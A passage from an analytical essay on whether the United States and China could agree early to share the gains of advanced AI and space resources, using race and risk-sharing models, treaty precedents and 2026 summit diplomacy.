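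Knowledge of who is ahead also affects how dangerously countries race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Skimping on safety therefore improves a team's chance of winning but makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

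The model compares three situations, in which the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger rises as the teams know more.

Suppose there are two teams, each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety, because a small cut in safety would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the risk. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, and the average risk of disaster is 33%. If each knows both capabilities, the average risk is 42%.

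When everything is known, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A team that leads by 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.25, because any more would tempt its rival to overtake it by taking even greater risks. The risk of disaster is then 75%. A team that leads by 1 or more chooses full safety, which happens in a quarter of races. Discovering the size of the lead therefore raises the risk of disaster if the lead is small and lowers it if the lead is large.

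*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2023) found that whether more knowledge of relative capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on the kind of race. It is therefore risky to base a general policy of secrecy on the earlier model. However, with American and Chinese models a few months apart, the present race looks more like the close one in which Armstrong and colleagues found knowledge harmful.

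Two governments that want an early deal need some shared idea of the odds of winning before they can agree how to divide the gains, and they may get it only by revealing how close they are. But in the model, knowing how close they are makes them take greater risks if they then fail to agree. Publishing capabilities is therefore safer as part of a negotiation than instead of one.

### What might become clear first, and how much time that would leave

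The leader in AI will probably become clear before anyone knows what the lead means for space. Governments can already compare models and count chips, though imperfectly, but they can't test a self-replicating factory before one exists. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, many years could pass between a clear American lead in AI and clear American control of space. China's bargaining position would weaken during that time, but the United States would still have a reason to insure itself against losing.

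A fast industrial explosion would leave much less time to negotiate. Suppose a country's automated industry starts at a thousandth of the size of the world's existing industry. It would match the rest in ten years if it doubled every year, or in ten months if it doubled every month. Negotiating the 1982 law of the sea took nine years, and negotiating the Antarctic minerals convention took about seven. The Svalbard commission needed only about three months, but an obvious winner was already offering terms. With monthly doubling, the two powers would probably have to reach agreement before the race for AI was settled.

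Surveys might instead show that space was valuable while the AI race was still open. Under the insurance model, this would be the best time to bargain, since the stakes would be high and neither side could be sure of winning. The historical cases are discouraging, because states failed to agree on automatic rifles, aerial bombing and Svalbard in roughly those conditions. But losing in those cases did not threaten anything like permanent subordination, so the motive for insurance was weaker.

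It could also become clear first who will control space, if one country's launch industry occupied the best sites before AI changed much else. The other powers could watch this over several years and bargain as each site filled up. They would know who was winning, so they would probably have to offer something in return, as other states did when they accepted Norway's claim to Svalbard.

In all these sequences, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the United States or China will win. The rest of the world has received less than a fifth of the AI computing power added since 2022, and very few countries can launch large spacecraft. A deal that depended on uncertainty about who will win could therefore leave most countries out.

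## Could a deal made in uncertainty hold once the winner is known?

Suppose the United States and China agree to divide the resources of space equally while neither can tell which of them will win. Some years later, one clearly has won. The loser now depends on the deal, and the winner would be richer without it. Both governments could foresee this when they signed, and if they expect the winner to abandon the treaty, it doesn't insure either of them against losing.

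Uncertainty about who will win can help governments reach a deal, but that uncertainty is gone by the time the winner has to honor it. The insurance model leaves out this commitment problem. Forethought considers resource-sharing between great powers the most promising kind of early agreement but also the least tractable, because no higher authority can make the winner share.

### When a leader has reason to keep sharing

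A leader that breaks a deal gains something at once and loses whatever future cooperation would have brought it. It has reason to keep the deal as long as

G ≤ B × δ / (1 − δ)

where G is the one-time gain from breaking the deal, B is how much better off the leader is in each later year with cooperation than without it, and δ is its discount factor, meaning what a unit next year is worth to it today.

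Suppose breaking the deal would bring the leader 40 units, and cooperation is worth 5 units a year. If δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 45 units today and the leader keeps the deal. If δ is 0.8, it is worth only 20 and the leader breaks it.

B depends on the other side's ability to stop trading, retaliate by force, or one day take the lead and do the same in return. A state with a decisive strategic advantage need not worry about any of these, so B falls to zero and any gain is reason enough to break the deal. B may even be negative, because each further year of sharing means handing over resources for nothing in return. In that case, a leader that cares more about the distant future has more reason to keep everything.

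### Sharing without a court

Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studied two people whose incomes vary from year to year while their total stays the same. Each year the richer one can give some income to the poorer one, but nobody can force her to. She gives because she is sure to be poor again one day. The worst punishment available for refusing is that all sharing ends for good, and equal sharing can last only if

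u(1/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ u(y) + δV

where u is utility, y is the highest income either can have, and V is the value of living on one's own income ever after.

In one of Kocherlakota's examples, one person gets the whole unit of income each period and the other gets nothing, with equal odds. Utility is the square root of income, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. Equal sharing is worth 1.41 to the richer person and refusing to share is worth 1.5, so she refuses. If each period lasts ten years, a δ of 0.5 corresponds to a discount rate of about 7% a year, so it implies less impatience than it might seem to.

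Some sharing can still continue. With the same numbers, the richer person would hand over at most 36% and keep 64%. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that the best long-run arrangement is full sharing if people are patient enough and incomplete sharing if they are less patient. A treaty that gives a somewhat larger share to whoever is ahead may therefore outlast one that requires equal shares.

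In Kocherlakota's model, last year's luck has no effect on this year's, but a technological lead usually lasts for a while. We can extend the example by letting the richer side stay richer each year unless the lead changes hands. The richer side then still shares equally as long as its discount rate is no more than √2 times the yearly chance of losing the lead.

| Yearly chance that the lead changes hands | Average length of a lead | Highest discount rate at which the leader shares equally |
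| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 years | 71% |
| 20% | 5 years | 28% |
| 10% | 10 years | 14% |
| 5% | 20 years | 7% |
| 1% | 100 years | 1.4% |
| 0% | Permanent | None |

A government that discounts the future at 5% a year would keep sharing as long as leads lasted less than about 28 years on average. This supports Buchanan and Tullock's point that turnover keeps dominant groups interested in fair rules. American and Chinese AI models have changed places often enough to belong near the top of the table, but a decisive strategic advantage would put the leader in the bottom row.

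The model also assumes that income is perishable, so nobody can save or invest it. In an industrial explosion, the leader would spend its share on more factories, which would extend its lead. An equal division that was stable in the early years could become unstable because of what the leader built with its half.

### How much trust a deal needs

A deal may be worth signing even if the rival would probably break it. In Forethought's race for 10,000 units at even odds, racing has an expected utility of 2 and half the total has a utility of 3.7. Suppose a government would honour an equal split but doubts that its rival would. If the government wins, it gets 3.7. If it loses, it gets 3.7 if the rival keeps its word and 0 otherwise. It should sign if it thinks the chance that the rival would keep its word is at least 8%, or 42% with square-root utility.

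These low thresholds apply only if signing does not make the government less likely to win. A treaty that required it to slow its research or open its laboratories could help a cheating rival. If keeping the treaty cut the honest side's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, the 8% threshold would rise to 23%. Promises to share are therefore easier to accept than promises to slow down, but they do not stop one side from gaining the power to break them.

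### Keeping the two sides in balance

Forethought's first remedy is for both powers to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal safely. Each would monitor the other and retaliate against small violations. This works only if both can see what the other has, no single violation could be decisive, and both care enough about the future. American and Soviet arms control relied on similar monitoring, with satellites and later on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited missile defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other.

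The weakness of such a deal is that a state might secretly build up the technology it needs to break away. Suppose two powers agree to double their industry once a year, but one secretly doubles it every month. If inspectors came every three months, the cheat's industry could be 6.7 times as large as its rival's before they noticed. Monthly inspections would reduce that to 1.9 times. The faster machines can copy themselves, the more often inspectors have to come.

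Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* is more optimistic about detection. It argues that spying would make faster AI progress very hard to hide, and that few leaders want an economy that doubles every six months, because such growth could threaten their position. One country could pledge to build only a certain number of power stations a year, keep to that number, and invite the other to do the same. This seems workable for power stations and chip factories, which are large and slow to build. Software is harder to monitor, and a breakthrough might need no new buildings.

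### Why a fixed term can restart the race

Forethought also suggests renegotiating in stages, starting with a deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about twenty years. Governments could sign it without binding themselves on questions they do not yet understand. But the weaker side could lose most of its protection at renewal, as in the earlier example that ended in a 96 to 4 split.

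An end date also weakens the deal in the years before it expires. In the earlier example, future cooperation under a permanent deal was worth 45 units, more than the 40 a leader could gain by breaking it. In the first year of a twenty-year deal, the remaining nineteen years of cooperation are worth only 38.9. A leader that would have kept the permanent deal would break this one immediately, unless it expected the other side to renew.

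Even if both sides keep the deal, each has a reason to prepare for the next negotiation. Suppose they share 10 units a year equally under a twenty-year deal, and a stronger position at renewal would permanently raise one side's share from 5 units to 6. At a discount rate of 5%, that increase is worth 20 units on the day of renewal, 15.7 five years earlier, and 7.5 on the day they sign. So each side could justify spending a year and a half of its income from the deal on getting ahead, starting the day it signs. If both do so, they may end up with neither ahead, and both poorer and more suspicious.

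Forethought argues that the thirty-year review provision may have made the Antarctic Treaty feasible, partly because governments did not know what the continent's resources were worth. The American records give little support to this, since the negotiators left minerals out. Antarctica's Madrid Protocol does suggest a safer design, in which the mining ban continues after a review unless governments ratify a change, so a state cannot get better terms just by waiting for a date.

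Limiting a deal to certain resources has a similar weakness. If two powers shared the asteroids but left the Sun's energy to whoever could collect it, the power that won the energy could probably take the asteroids too. A limited deal is safest when no one could use the resources it leaves out to overturn it.

### Machines, deposits and referees

Each power could try to bind itself to the deal by putting AI systems in charge of retaliation and programming them to retaliate even when doing so no longer helped. Forethought compares this to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack, except that AI could match its response to the size of the violation. Alternatively, each power could install systems that would damage its own economy if it broke the deal.

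This reduces G in the commitment condition. A winner that could gain 5,000 units by cheating would keep the deal if cheating also triggered a loss of more than 5,000. Inspection is the hard part, because a government has to be sure that its rival's system would punish its own makers and that nobody could secretly switch it off. If a broken sensor registered a false violation, the system would also punish a state that had kept its word.

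A deposit is a simpler way for parties to bind themselves. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) studies people who pay part of their income into escrow before they know whether they will have a good year. The deposit makes them less tempted to refuse payment afterwards, and a large enough deposit makes full insurance possible. Applied to Kocherlakota's example, Karaivanov's condition requires a deposit of about 16% of what the lucky side receives.

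Great powers would struggle to use this method. Karaivanov assumes an insurer that always keeps its own promises, and no such institution has authority over the United States and China. The deposits would also be too small. In Forethought's race, even everything a power owns today would be only a thousandth of the prize. Karaivanov also finds that deposits do not help when people can hide their income, a serious limit where governments and companies keep their best AI secret.

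The two powers could instead build the missing institution. Forethought imagines an impartial military force, run by AI systems that both sides had designed and strong enough to deter either from breaking the deal. In the past, any enforcer that strong would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought hopes that AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify, but if either hope proves wrong, the force could still be captured.

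A gentler version is for the powers to merge some of their functions, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. They might develop frontier AI jointly, so that neither could pull ahead with it alone. This seems more familiar than a robot army, but each step requires the kind of trust that the deal was meant to replace. It also leaves a single very powerful organisation that somebody would have to control.

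Forethought is "fairly unsure" but more hopeful than not, and expects a working deal to combine several of these methods. That hope is reasonable if power shifts over years and each side can respond to small violations. If one side could win in weeks, a balance of power and monitoring would offer little protection, and the deal would depend on untested machines or institutions.

### Promising shares before anyone has won

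The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought collaboration on advanced AI would be harder to arrange when development was close to succeeding, because the leader would know it was ahead and have less self-interested reason to share. But he doubted that governments would sign a formal worldwide agreement before they took superintelligence seriously. For the time being, he preferred to promote a norm that superintelligence should serve the common good. He added that companies could promise to share any profits above an extremely high threshold.

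Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed that suggestion in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a binding commitment to give away a share of any profits above an extreme level, such as 1% of the world's output. Signing would cost a company little because none could expect to earn that much. The clause therefore relies at least as much on companies expecting to give up little as on uncertainty about which company will win.

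No leading AI company adopted the clause in the five years after its publication. OpenAI had gone further in one respect in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter. That stake may prove very valuable, but the company changed the terms after it became clear how much they might matter.

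Forethought would extend the idea from companies, which are subject to courts, to governments, which have no court above them. In *How to Make the Future Better*, it suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. It argues that the United States should prefer 80% of a very large total to an 80% chance of all of it. A risk-averse government would prefer this before the outcome was known. But after winning, it would be choosing between 80% and 100%, and China would have given up the research programme that might have let it object.

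### Space rules that wait for a trigger

Governments could also limit claims in space before deciding how to divide it. Forethought proposes temporary restrictions on taking or using space resources, through treaties, bilateral agreements or norms. These limits would also make other deals easier to keep. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that could not claim much of it would find it harder to outgrow all the others.

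Governments could write the rules now but have some of them take effect only when a trigger is met, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or a space economy 1% as large as the Earth's. The parties to the Moon Agreement instead promised to write rules later, when exploitation was about to become feasible. Countries that think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely would expect to give up little by agreeing to conditional rules.

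The definition of a "space economy" would matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* values the private space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion, so growth in satellite services might nearly set off a 1% trigger before any off-world mining began. If the trigger counted only off-world mining and manufacturing, it might come too late. An industry that doubled every month could grow from 1% of the Earth's economy to the same size in under seven months, and by then one country might own most of that industry.

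The trigger also does not solve the commitment problem. Once the rules begin to bind, the leader can dispute the figures or withdraw. A trigger that came early and depended on something other countries could observe, such as the mass launched beyond Earth orbit, would make this harder.

Forethought thinks agreement may be easiest on resources beyond the solar system. A new treaty could require international consent for any claim to them, and few governments would object to such a clause today. 80,000 Hours reasons that states can be generous with very distant gains because they care so little about them, though it adds that this may not hold in practice. The same indifference makes their promises weak evidence of how they will behave later. A state that signs because the gains are centuries away may change its mind if AI brings them within decades.

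### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

The main objection to early deals is that they bind people who don't yet understand what they are giving up. These people may later realise that they reasoned poorly even given what they could have known, unlike someone who loses a fair bet by insuring a house that never burns down. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of shares, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

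Governments have more advisers than those citizens had, but they would be deciding for people not yet born, about resources whose uses nobody can foresee. A bad commitment could also become permanent if AI enforced it. Forethought itself recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless someone renews them. It cites Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Countries began with interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, which fits the theory that states expecting to rise prefer short commitments.

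One reply to the objection is to cap what anyone can promise. Forethought suggests a limit of perhaps 10% of an individual's eventual claim. A similar cap would work well between states. For example, the two racing powers could each promise the other 10% of whatever they win, instead of half.

| Promise to the loser | Loser receives | Share of the full insurance benefit, logarithmic utility | Share of the full insurance benefit, square-root utility |
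| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 87% | 63% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

The first thousand units provide most of the benefit because they rescue the loser from near ruin. The capped deal is also easier to enforce, since the winner would gain only 1,000 units by breaking it, compared with 5,000 for breaking an equal split. If either side had misjudged the stakes, it would not have signed away most of its future. The capped deal looks like a better starting point than an equal split, at least for powers that fear subordination more than they want to dominate.

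Another reply is to let somebody void a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. Courts already void contracts in extreme cases, such as when someone signed under duress. Forethought suggests that the parties could name a future AI model to judge whether they had understood their bargain. Between states, however, a broad voiding clause would give the winner a respectable excuse to abandon the deal, because it could argue that nobody in 2026 understood what half the solar system was worth. A review that could change how the parties used their resources, but not their minimum shares, would be harder to abuse.

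### Countries outside the bargain

Forethought's basic case for early deals is that they improve both parties' prospects and hurt nobody else. This may not be true when two states divide something that belongs to neither. If the United States and China split the solar system between them, Brazil and Nigeria would lose whatever chance they had of a share. They might still prefer the split to a single winner, because two rival powers would have some reason to compete for their support.

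A few of the outsiders have leverage. *How to Make the Future Better* points out that essential parts of chip production are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and that the factories and machines take a long time to replace. Those countries could demand a share in return for supplying the leader during the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Their leverage would probably shrink as the leader built its own factories, so they too would do better to bargain early.

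Countries without chips or rockets have much less to offer, but they could still help enforce a deal. A leader that broke its promise to a rival would face more serious consequences if a hundred other governments had signed the same treaty and stood to lose from the breach. The weaker of the two powers therefore has some reason to bring in others. Guaranteeing every country even a small share might be worthwhile because more countries would then want the deal kept, unless the leader had become strong enough to ignore them all.

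### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but their public statements give no sign that they discussed dividing its gains. Specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the consultation channels announced at the May summit uncertain. The two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

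Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list also covers tariffs and drug enforcement, but not space or future resources. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

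The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work.

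A rule about human involvement is much easier to accept than a rule about shares because it does not require the winner to hand anything over, but it is hard to verify. Almost every remedy for the commitment problem needs monitoring. The incident channel and the dialogue could eventually help with that, but so far they only provide a way to talk.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tried to lengthen its lead by tightening restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to stay ahead and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. A government that believes this has little reason to offer equal shares, although it might still make a smaller promise as insurance. AsiaOne reports that the two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main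 unresolved issue is tariffs.
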